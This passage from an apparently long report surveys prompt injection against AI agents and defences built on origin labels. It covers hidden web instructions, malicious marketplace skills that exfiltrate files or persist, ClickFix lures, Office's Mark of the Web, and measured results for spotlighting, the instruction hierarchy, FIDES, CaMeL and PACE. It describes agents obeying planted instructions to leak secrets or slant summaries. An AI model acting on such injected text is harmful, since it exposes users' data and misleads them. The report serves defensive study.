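Still, this check suits a computer much better than a person, because it needs no judgement about what the document means and a person would tire of running it on every file. A user gate could run the check before the user decides and show them any text that the normal view leaves out.

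### Instructions in the parts of a page that nobody sees

Prompt injection on the web is also usually hidden text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and used two other search services to find more. They checked the matches by hand and confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages.

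About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends with the page. Many of the rest used tiny letters, text that matched the background colour, or similar tricks. In total, about 87% were invisible to a visitor. The team could confirm only 236 as visible, and most of the remainder had disappeared by the time they checked.

Even a careful user who reads a page in the browser before sharing it would therefore miss nearly all of these instructions. Pasting a copied passage instead of sharing the whole page would keep most of the instructions out, as long as the page doesn't alter the clipboard.

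Most of the injections weren't meant to harm the person using the agent. More than half were meant to disrupt automated reading, usually by making the model produce nonsense. Others told AI systems not to reuse the content or were designed to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, source or job candidate, and only 13 were designed to extract private data.

They were also rare, at roughly one page in 124,000 in the main sample. Khodayari and colleagues call this a lower bound because their method misses unusual wording, most other languages, and pages that show hostile text only to AI agents. They also cite a Google report that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

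The team then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of attempts when they received plain text, and in about 1% when they received the page's code or a structured snapshot. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of attempts on plain text. The page's code shows when an instruction came from a hidden part of the page, and plain text loses that information. Some models failed on the code, though, because it was too long.

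These rates are far below the 80% at ICML, probably because most of the web injections used stock phrases that told the model to abandon its task. Developers have trained models against those phrases. The test itself may also have lowered the rates, because about half of the injections the team had found were in server headers, and only one of the four formats included headers.

### Skills that the user installs

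Users can also add instructions to an agent permanently by installing a *skill*, which is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes programs, for doing a particular job. People download skills from public marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves the agent OpenClaw. When a task calls for a skill, the agent loads the skill's instructions into its context and follows them.

Installing a skill is much closer to telling the model to follow a text than to asking it to read one. Even a model that ignores instructions in documents would follow those in a skill, because the skill is useless otherwise. The decision to install a skill therefore matters more than the decision to attach an invoice, and a mistake does more damage.

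*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for editing presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a "backup" program on the finished file, and the program sends the file to an outside server. The user believes they have added a presentation tool, and even to someone who reads the instructions, the backup looks like a sensible precaution. They would have to read the program as well to find out where the file goes.

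Some malicious skills keep working after the user stops using them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one that, after a single use, made the agent download and run the attacker's code in every later session. Skills can also disguise an attack as part of the job, for example by presenting password theft as a login step.

In a campaign called ClawHavoc, which researchers disclosed in February 2026, criminals published skills on ClawHub that showed fake error messages with a command for users to paste in as the fix. The command installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub. The first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later reports raised the total to 1,184.

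The best count for 2026 comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 66,157 skills from ClawHub. Their software flagged 2,473 as suspicious. After running skills in isolation and reviewing them by hand, the team confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the total. That percentage doesn't account for how often people installed each skill, so the risk to a typical user could be much higher or lower.

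Other counts differ widely, partly because researchers define "malicious" differently and attackers publish many copies of the same skill. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reported 157 malicious skills among 98,380, with one actor behind more than half of the activity. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked those 157 in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and could confirm malicious intent in only 95. They also reduced the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* to 193 distinct ones, of which they confirmed 148 as malicious. Nobody has yet published a similar check of the 627.

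Marketplaces remove malicious skills when researchers report them, as they did with all 157 in the earlier study. But they do so only after the skills have been published, and an attacker can publish a new copy with very little effort. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven marketplaces, including 262 on three that already had security checks.

### Warnings about half of what is on offer

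Some marketplaces scan skills automatically and show users the results, but the scanners warn about so many skills that the results are hard to use when deciding what to install. One scanner on ClawHub, from NVIDIA, recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills that Yang and colleagues looked up. Following this advice would mean giving up almost half the marketplace, and users who installed the skills anyway would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

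The best marketplace scanner that Yang and colleagues tested missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If it scanned 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would catch about 95 of those but also flag about 1,760 harmless ones. Only about one warning in twenty would be correct. These error rates come from test collections and may differ on a real marketplace, but any scanner with many false alarms will give mostly wrong warnings when attacks are rare.

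Users can't easily rely on other people's opinions either. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars and no comments. Three scanners gave conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Someone deciding whether to install a little-known skill may therefore have only its author's description and two or three conflicting scanner verdicts.

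### Rule files and ordinary requests

Programmers can also give a coding agent *rule files*, which contain standing instructions for its work. Like skills, these files often come from other people, and the agent reads them before it starts on the user's request. The 2026 counts cover only skills, so they don't show how common malicious rule files are.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related danger, in which a programmer uses an agent on a project that an attacker has altered. They added harmful code to copies of 20 real software projects and ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, on them 1,920 times. The code tried to send a secret to an outside server. The programmer believes the project is normal and has no reason to mention security.

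The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. An agent fixing a bug reads the code selectively, while an agent running the tests runs whatever they contain, including the attacker's addition. Few programmers would expect fixing a bug to be the safer request, or see either request as a decision to trust a stranger.

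Zhu and colleagues also added rules that told the agent to be careful, for example by not running code it hadn't verified. The agent then warned the user more often, but the attacks' success rate did not fall significantly. In many cases the warning came after the harmful code had run.

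## Office macros: replacing a user's click with a record of origin

For many years, a Microsoft Office user could run a macro, a program embedded in a document, with one click, even if the document came from a stranger. In 2022 Microsoft removed that option for files from the internet, and Office began blocking macros based on a label that Windows attaches to downloads. This change offers the closest real-world comparison between relying on a user's approval and relying on provenance labels, and security companies tracked how attackers responded.

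### The "Enable Content" button

A finance department might use a macro, a small program inside an Office document, to pull figures into a monthly report. But a macro can also download and run other software, which made macros popular with criminals.

Users had to take two steps before Office ran a macro in a document from the internet. The document opened in Protected View, an isolated mode that blocks many kinds of malicious content. Once the user left that mode, Office showed a security warning with an "Enable Content" button. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, clicking the button also made the file a "trusted document", whose macros ran from then on without another prompt.

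According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, attackers usually convinced recipients that a document's content was important and that they had to enable macros to see it. A bookkeeper who wanted to read an invoice would click the button that enabled macros, not realizing that this ran a program.

### What Windows writes beside a downloaded file

Suppose the bookkeeper downloads a spreadsheet in Chrome. Chrome saves it and passes the file's source address to Windows, which attaches a hidden piece of data called Zone.Identifier, also known as the Mark of the Web. It contains a line such as "ZoneId=3", where the number stands for a zone: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, explains the mark in the blog text/plain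 (2016).

Current versions of Windows also record the address of the file and of the page that linked to it. Red Canary's *Mark of the Web Bypass* shows the mark on a copy of PuTTY, a remote login program, that was hosted on one site and linked from another. If the two addresses belong to different zones, Windows generally uses the less trusted zone. A file from a trusted site can therefore count as an internet file if the user found the link on an ordinary web page. Biba's milder integrity rule works in much the same way.

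When someone opens a marked file, the program that handles it can look up the zone. SmartScreen does this before a downloaded program starts, as part of checking the program's reputation, and Office does it to decide whether to use Protected View. The user doesn't have to notice or judge anything. The mark depends only on where the file came from, so persuasive wording in a document doesn't affect it, and a genuine invoice and a malicious one from the same website get the same mark.

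### The 2022 default

The Mark of the Web was nearly twenty years old by 2022, and Office already used it for Protected View. Microsoft changed how Office handles macros in files with the mark. Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* quotes Microsoft's announcement that users would no longer be able to enable such content "with a click of a button". The new banner warns of a security risk and offers only a "Learn More" button.

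Office runs macros from trusted folders and macros digitally signed by a publisher the computer trusts. It then applies any policy the organisation has set. If the user had enabled the file's macros before the change, they keep running; otherwise, Office blocks them.

The user can still override the block, but has to find the file in its folder, open its Properties and tick "Unblock", which deletes the mark. The page behind "Learn More" explains how, according to an advisory from the Irish government's cyber security centre (NCSC Ireland, 2022). Giving permission is therefore slower and less obvious than before. Some of the benefit may come from these extra steps rather than from the mark, and the change gives no way to separate the two effects.

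Microsoft rolled out the new default slowly. It announced the change in February 2022 and introduced it to preview users on 12 April. In July it suspended the change without warning customers, then resumed on 20 July, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022). Users on Current Channel, which gets new features early, started receiving the change on 27 July, and organisations on the slowest update schedule started receiving it in January 2023. The default applies only to Office on Windows.

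### Fewer macros, more disk images

Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's counts for VBA, the main macro language, as just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June.

Over the same months, the use of ISO files, a type of disk image, rose by more than 150%. The number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files, which can start other programs, rose by 1,675%, though growth that fast usually means there were very few to begin with.

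Most of this happened before the new default reached ordinary users. Proofpoint attributes it to attackers adapting to Microsoft's announcements, including an earlier one about blocking an older kind of Excel macro. That is plausible, but a few large groups can shift counts this small. For example, use of the older Excel macros spiked in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active.

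Other sources report a shift in the same direction. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* reports fewer detections of popular Office formats at Sophos, another security company, along with attacks using archives and disk images. NCSC Ireland, which has no product to sell, also described attackers turning to disk images and shortcuts because of the macro change. But these sources describe what attackers sent, and a fall in macro attachments doesn't show that fewer computers were infected.

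Attackers chose disk images because Windows often didn't mark the files inside them. An ISO file, for example, holds the contents of a whole disk. When a user downloaded one, Windows marked the ISO file but not a spreadsheet inside it. Office therefore treated the spreadsheet as a local file and offered the old "Enable Content" button, so the user's click was again the main defence.

### Other ways to lose the mark

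The mark can be missing even without an attack. FAT32, a format common on USB sticks, can't store it, so a file copied to a FAT32 stick loses it. Lawrence found that Outlook 2010 marked an attachment when the user saved it but not when the user dragged it into a folder. Command-line download tools may never write the mark, and Firefox doesn't write it for downloads from a private window, according to Mozilla's *Downloads*.

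Programs that unpack archives also have to copy the mark to each extracted file. 7-Zip, a popular free one, has a history of trouble with this. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411* describes a flaw in which 7-Zip didn't copy the mark to files in an archive inside another archive. On 25 September 2024, Trend Micro found attackers using the flaw, and 7-Zip released a fix on 30 November.

The attackers emailed Ukrainian organisations from hacked accounts belonging to Ukrainian government bodies and businesses. One message went to a car manufacturer's helpdesk. One archive, called "Documents and payments", contained a second archive that looked like a Word document because its name ended in ".doc" with a Cyrillic "с" in place of the Latin letter. The second archive held a link to a further download, which contained malware disguised as a PDF payment order. Because the mark was missing, Windows opened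 the link without its usual checks.

The recipient still had to open one file after another. But the messages came from real accounts and concerned payments, so a careful person might well have opened them, as the bookkeeper might open an invoice sent from a supplier's hacked account.

Microsoft has since gone further with some file types. In 2024, attackers sent people files for the Management Console, a Windows tool for administrators. Windows showed a standard warning, and if the user accepted it, the file could run the attacker's code. Microsoft replaced the warning with an outright block on such files from the internet. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2024) explains that practically all legitimate Management Console files come with the computer, so the block rarely affects users.

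The new check also treats a file as untrusted if Windows can't determine its zone. But Windows treats a local file with no mark as coming from the computer itself, so a download that has lost its mark still passes.

### ClickFix: persuading the user to run the command

Since 2024, many attackers have avoided sending a file that Windows could check. In a ClickFix attack, the attacker uses a web page to persuade visitors to paste a command and run it on their own computers.

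Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) traces the technique to email campaigns between March and June 2024. In one, attackers sent tens of thousands of emails about invoices and payments to organisations in the United States and Canada. The attachment opened a page that looked like a Word document with an error message and a "How to fix" button. Clicking the button copied a command to the clipboard, and the page then explained how to open Windows Terminal and paste it. The macro documents used much the same pretext, in which the reader supposedly had to do something technical before the content would appear.

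Later versions imitate the "verify you are human" checks on ordinary websites. When the visitor ticks the box, code on the page copies the command. The instructions are to press the Windows key and R, which opens a box for running programs, then paste it and press Enter. The command typically downloads software that steals passwords or gives the attacker control of the computer.

The Mark of the Web offers little protection here. The command arrives as text, so there is no file to mark. Files the command downloads may never get a mark, and Windows skips its usual checks on marked files when someone starts them from a command line.

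ClickFix takes more effort from the victim than "Enable Content" did, but an attacker can make up for a low success rate by reaching many people. Microsoft describes a campaign on film-streaming sites whose advertisements could send tens or possibly hundreds of thousands of visitors a day to scam pages, including a ClickFix page. If 50,000 people a day saw the instructions and one in a thousand followed them, the attacker would compromise 50 computers a day.

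RH-ISAC's *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments* cites the security company ESET's finding that ClickFix activity rose 517% from late 2024 to the first half of 2025. It also cites Microsoft's 2025 report, in which ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases where the company's Defender Experts team saw how attackers first got in. Phishing accounted for 35%, according to SC Media.

ClickFix remained common in 2026. Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*, reports that the security company ReliaQuest ranked it the leading way to deliver malware. According to SecurityBrief UK, it accounted for 14.9% of initial access activity in incidents between March and May. On 19 October, Netskope's *Threat Stats* listed it first among threats reaching the company's customers.

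The 47% and 14.9% figures come from different customers and use different methods, so they don't imply a decline. ReliaQuest, for instance, estimates ClickFix's prevalence from the standard attack techniques it involves, according to Cyber Daily's *ClickFix spear-phishing technique tops Q2 malware charts* (2026). Rapid7 (2026) found that in the first quarter of 2026, attackers got in more often through software flaws than through social engineering.

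It's hard to say how much of this is due to the macro block. ClickFix appeared more than a year after the new default reached most Office users, and attackers might have discovered it anyway. The shift from macros to disk images is much better evidence that the block pushed attackers to other methods, because it was quick and the new formats evaded the check Microsoft had added.

Warnings have had some effect on ClickFix too. Early versions sent people to Windows Terminal, which warns about pasting several lines at once. Microsoft suspects that these warnings put victims off and led attackers to switch to the Run box. Apple added a prompt for pasting into the Mac's Terminal in March 2026, but in August Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that still persuaded Mac users to paste commands there. Microsoft suggests that employers disable the Run box for staff who never need it, which is closer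 to switching off macros than to warning people about them.

### Could pasted text have a label?

Copied text can already carry a record of its origin. Lawrence points out in text/plain's *Attack Techniques* that the clipboard can hold an item in several formats at once, and that browsers use one of them for the source address. Internet Explorer began doing this in 2011. Chromium, which Chrome and Edge are built on, now adds a format called "Chromium internal source URL", and Firefox has an equivalent. A program that receives pasted text could read the address, use Windows to look up which zone it belongs to, and warn the user if necessary.

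Lawrence proposes this as a defence against ClickFix, but an AI application could use the same information. If the bookkeeper copied a paragraph from a supplier's website, the application could store the page's address with the paragraph and mark the paragraph as outside text before sending it to the model. The model would then not have to infer which words were the user's own.

An application can do part of this without the address. It can detect which words were pasted, so it could mark all of them as possibly someone else's. The address would then be useful mainly for exceptions, such as text from the company's own website.

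Those exceptions would need care, because the address identifies a site and not an author. A stranger's email copied from a webmail page would have the mail service's address, and a hostile comment copied from a respected forum would have the forum's. Text copied from a PDF reader may have no address. If the user pastes a passage into a text editor and copies it again, the original address will probably be lost, much as the mark is lost when a file passes through a USB stick.

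A chatbot on a web page also depends on what the browser lets it read from the clipboard, and passing on full addresses can expose private information. An older form of the Mark of the Web saved the source address inside web pages, and attackers used Google to find pages whose saved addresses contained usernames and passwords. When a user drags text, Chromium records only the site it came from, which would be enough for most labels.

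A web page can add an instruction to the text a user copies, as in Samoilenko's demonstration. If the browser records the source when a page's code changes the clipboard, a label could cover both the added instruction and the passage the user selected. The label would show the application that the instruction didn't come from the user, even if the user never noticed it.

### What carries over to AI agents

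Office can refuse to run a macro and still show every figure in the spreadsheet, because the macro is separate from the text. An instruction aimed at an AI agent is part of the text, so an agent that refuses to read documents marked as coming from outside can't summarise the bookkeeper's invoices, nearly all of which come from outside. People can also manage without most strangers' macros and almost all Management Console files from the internet, but an agent that can't read outside documents loses much of its purpose.

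Keeping labels attached is difficult for agents too. An agent unpacks archives, extracts text from PDFs, writes summaries and saves notes for later sessions, and any of these steps could drop a label, as 7-Zip did. It would be safer to treat unlabelled text as untrusted, whereas Windows treats an unmarked file as local.

That rule would catch a lot of harmless material. *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web* (2025) studied 180 large files from nine people and found that 51% had a zone label, which was always the one for the internet. The rest may include both the participants' own work and downloads that had lost their label, and software can't tell the two apart from the missing label alone.

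Attackers could also try to get around an agent's labels by having the user enter the malicious text, as ClickFix does. An email might ask the bookkeeper to type a payment instruction into the agent's prompt. The software would then correctly record that the instruction came from the user's keyboard, even though the attacker wrote it.

Protected View is a better model for agents than the macro block, because it lets people read a document while limiting what the document can do. An agent could likewise read an invoice marked as coming from the internet with its email and payment tools switched off. The invoice's text might still influence the agent's summary, for example by leading it to recommend the supplier's products.

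## Tests of automatic origin labels for AI inputs

A record of where text came from protects an AI agent only if something acts on it, as Office does when it finds the Mark of the Web on a spreadsheet. A developer can mark outside text in the prompt and tell the model not to obey it, or train a model to give such text less authority. Both methods depend on the model behaving as intended. A developer can also keep the labels in separate software that checks each action the agent tries to take. That software can stop an attack even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, but it also blocks some actions the user wanted.

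### Marking outside text in the prompt

In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced *spotlighting*, which changes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The simplest version puts a marker before and after each document. A stronger version puts a special character between all the words, so a line of an invoice might read "40^boxes^of^paper". Another encodes the whole document, for example in Base64. In the instructions, the developer explains the marking and tells the model not to follow commands in marked text.

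Markers placed only at the start and end of a document are the weakest form of origin label. The middle of a long document looks like any other text, and an attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the document to make the next sentence look like the user's. Developers can make the markers random to prevent this attack.

Results with origin markers vary a lot. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tested them on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Ordinary delimiters cut the attack success rate from 21% to 9% on one test set and from 17% to 4% on another, but only from 24% to 22% on a third. Random markers did better than delimiters on the first and third sets, but on the second they raised the rate from 17% to 27%.

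Delimiters also help newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that delimiters cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna from 97.5% to 35% on the PASB test set, with almost no loss of useful work.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why marking helps only partly. The researchers hid a command in a web page telling an agent to send a file of secrets to an outside server, and measured how strongly the model's internal activity represented the passage as the user's own words. Attacks worked more often when this measure was high, even among passages with the same declared source. A model may therefore respond to how a passage sounds as well as to its label.

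*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes a mark that is harder to imitate. The software turns each outside document into a picture of black type on a white background, while the user's request stays as text. Any fake marker an attacker types into a document therefore appears as part of the picture.

### Training a model to treat sources differently

The *instruction hierarchy*, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, is a ranking that a model learns in training. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then text from tools and web pages. When two sources conflict, the model should follow the higher one.

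Early versions let many attacks through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which ready-made attacks worked 68% and 75% of the time against GPT-4o mini, a model with this training. Current models resist such attacks far better.

Zhang and colleagues instead build the source into the model's calculations. The application gives every token one of four labels, for the developer, the model's own earlier output, the user along with other permitted content, and untrusted content. When a language model processes a token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and draws most heavily on those with the highest scores. The new design changes the score to

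score = ordinary relevance + *B*(label of the current token, label of the earlier token)

*B* starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number when a token from the user or the model's answer would draw on untrusted text. A penalty of 10, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight by a factor of roughly 22,000. The penalty depends only on the labels, so clever wording can't reduce it.

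The team adapted four small open-weight models and tested them on four sets of attacks. On the three sets from outside the training data, attacks succeeded at most 0.05% of the time. On one of those sets, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time against a version of Mistral 7B that had the same training against attacks but no source labels. When the researchers switched off the penalty in the adapted Llama model, attacks succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time across the four sets, more often than against the original model.

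The team measured usefulness by giving the models 805 ordinary requests. A judge model preferred the adapted Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for Mistral was 42.7%.

These results probably overstate what a developer could expect. In the training data and the matching test set, the researchers gave each document a permitted label and put the untrusted label only on the attack they had inserted. A real application could identify an invoice as external but not identify the hostile line in it, so it would have to label the whole invoice untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content too. In the invoice example, the agent could barely read the total. The 805 requests don't measure this loss, because they test how well a model follows a user's instructions rather than whether it can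 use an untrusted document.

### How FIDES stops a payment

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, keep the labels outside the model and use information-flow control. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other processes emails and web pages but has no tools, and can only return values such as a date or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records before every tool call.

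*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels work in FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose its steps as it goes. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email. The request gets the label "trusted", and so does the agent's context, which contains nothing else from outside the system.

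The agent then opens the email. The software around the mail tool labels the body "untrusted", because a stranger could have written it. If that text enters the context, the context takes the lower of the two labels:

label of context = trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The symbol ⊔ means "combine, keeping the less trustworthy label". Everything the model writes from then on gets the combined label, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced its output.

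If the model obeys the grey line and proposes a payment to the attacker's account, the proposal and the account number both carry the untrusted label. FIDES allows a payment only if the proposal and all its details are trusted, so it refuses. It does this without examining the grey line, and it would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice.

FIDES tries to avoid such refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It stores the email's body under a name such as "email 1 body" and shows the model only the name. If the user wants the email forwarded to a colleague, the model can write "send email 1 body to Ana" without reading the body. A rule can allow an untrusted message to be sent as long as the recipient is trusted.

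If the task needs the content, the main model can query a second, isolated model about it. The isolated model's answer keeps the untrusted label, but the system can restrict its form. A yes or no can't contain an account number, so a rule may let the agent act on it, which is a narrow form of endorsement. The bookkeeper's agent could use this to check whether the total matches the purchase order and, if the answer is yes, pay the account listed in the company's own records. An attacker may still be able to change a no to a yes, but can't choose which account gets paid.

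### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. Against a standard agent running on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, once the team had corrected cases that AgentDojo scored incorrectly.

With no attack under way, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the standard agent. In banking, completion fell from 99% to 52.5%. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which FIDES deliberately blocks. Hiding text still helped, since the standard agent completed only 42% of tasks when the team added just the same checks to it. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the standard agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

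Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used almost three times as many tokens, but no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%.

PACE combines origin records with permissions derived from the user's request. Just before each tool call, it locks the call's details and looks up where each came from. It checks whether outside text or private data could have influenced a harmful call. It also lists the call's effects, such as who would receive a message, and compares them with what the user asked for.

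Li and colleagues argue that a review at the point of entry can't replace this check. In their example, an email skill's program sends whatever text the model supplies. Harmless instructions tell the model to fill in a template, while malicious ones tell it to copy a password from its context. A reviewer whose evidence looks the same in both cases can't safely remove the later check for either. A user who decides whether to admit a file before the agent has proposed anything faces the same limit.

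Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight sets of attacks with three recent models. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE cut the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 100% to 8%, and task completion fell from 74% to 72%. Across the full test sets, useful work fell by at most three percentage points.

A follow-up on 1,167 cases tested the parts of PACE separately. In the AgentDojo cases, the origin check alone stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 77% to 14%. The permission check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 65% of tasks. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to permissions. On another test set, the complete system reduced useful work from 67% to 33%, so the three-point figure doesn't hold for every mix of tasks.

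The main results come from different models and scoring methods, so they don't rank the systems:

| Method | Test set and model | Successful attacks, without and with | Useful work, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | PASB, GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.5%, 35% | 100%, 99% |
| Provenance-aware transformer | PI-Attack, Llama 3 8B | 21%, 0.03% | Roughly equal on ordinary requests |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | No figure, 0 within its scope | 84%, 77% |
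| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks, 0 | 84%, 50% |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100%, 8% | 74%, 72% |

Other teams have had less success with some of these systems. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with a Qwen model but 36% with GPT-5.6 Luna. They also ran FIDES on WASP, a test set for web browsing, and attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence (24% against 5% with GPT-5.6 Luna). This is surprising because FIDES mainly blocks actions, so the result may come from how FIDES was adapted to the test or how attacks were scored. Costa and colleagues had already found that AgentDojo counted some blocked actions as successful attacks.

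Agents that work through a command line may be harder to protect this way. Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified version of CaMeL's rules for such agents, along with a second set of permission controls, and tested both on five models. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate, although a defence that worked through the model did. They didn't test the complete CaMeL system, but the result shows that its main principle doesn't automatically transfer to command-line agents. A coding agent needs permission to run commands to do its job, and an attacker can use many of the same commands.

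### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed lists of attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences this way, using both automated search and human attackers. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for many of them.

Most of the defenses then failed more than 90% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues' summary. Spotlighting failed more than 95% of the time, as did Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Human attackers succeeded 100% of the time.

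Training has improved since then, but attackers still succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an AI attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before it reached the user, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can look for a known password but has no comparable way to recognise a misleading summary.

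The provenance-aware transformer resisted rewritten attacks better than other trained models did. Zhang and colleagues tested it with two programs that used the model's internal workings to search for effective attack wording. The attacks succeeded about half the time against the original Llama model and less than 2% of the time against the adapted one.

Adaptive tests of defences outside the model have been small. Li and colleagues chose 30 attack targets and gave an automated attacker up to 50 runs for each. The attacker reached 21 targets when the agent had no defence and none when PACE was on. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

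*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action across an enforced boundary. But they sometimes changed the model's answer, for example into a translation or a haiku.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules but does not track where the call's details came from. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27%. An attack written to defeat Progent succeeded slightly less often, at 2.6%. It disguised the harmful action as a routine step, which may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. The team tried only one such template on a small, old model, and the team's company builds security tools of this kind.

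None of these tests approaches the scale of *The Attacker Moves Second*. A mathematical proof can cover every wording an attacker might try, but only under stated conditions. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a certain kind of agent gives away nothing extra if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than the first time the agent reads outside text.

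If an agent loses its email tool only after reading a hostile email and then an account number, it may already have sent the number. The proof applies to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every step. It also assumes that each injection causes a single tool call.

### Where labels go wrong

A correct label can still give a false sense of safety when an attacker takes over a trusted source. Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could accept a password-reset link only from trusted senders, since mail servers can verify an address. A message from a supplier's hacked account would pass that check, because the label identifies the account but not the person using it.

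Software can also assign the wrong label. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a developer using FIDES forgets to label some data, the system treats it as trusted, much as Windows treats an unmarked file as local. The AgentDojo test couldn't reveal such mistakes because the team had marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of attacks to work from.

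Someone may also alter the labels after the software has assigned them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few reported protecting the records against tampering.

Labels can also spread until they block most of an agent's work. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, and the list's untrusted label contributed to the task's failure. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to the standard agent, without hiding any text, its completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%.

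In other cases the label disappears. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential forecast to its memory and puts the figures in a report three days later. Unless the software stores the label with the note, the later session has no record of where the figures came from.

Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios to test whether software could trace outside content to the actions it affected. Their own program scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, and an auditor based on FIDES scored 0.52. That gap may exaggerate FIDES's weaknesses. In one scenario, a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool, and the FIDES-based auditor misses the connection. In FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it, any call the model makes after reading the result would inherit the result's untrusted label.

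Some attacks never trigger a check because they only change what the agent tells the user. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless, and CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that only change text from its scope. Under either system, the invoice's request to mention printer ink would succeed if the model that writes the summary followed it. An email could also make the agent leave an urgent deadline out of a summary. The harm occurs when the user acts on the summary.

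Data can also leak through the agent's choices, such as which of two web addresses it opens. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, and Costa and colleagues say FIDES doesn't stop them either.

### When the user pastes the text

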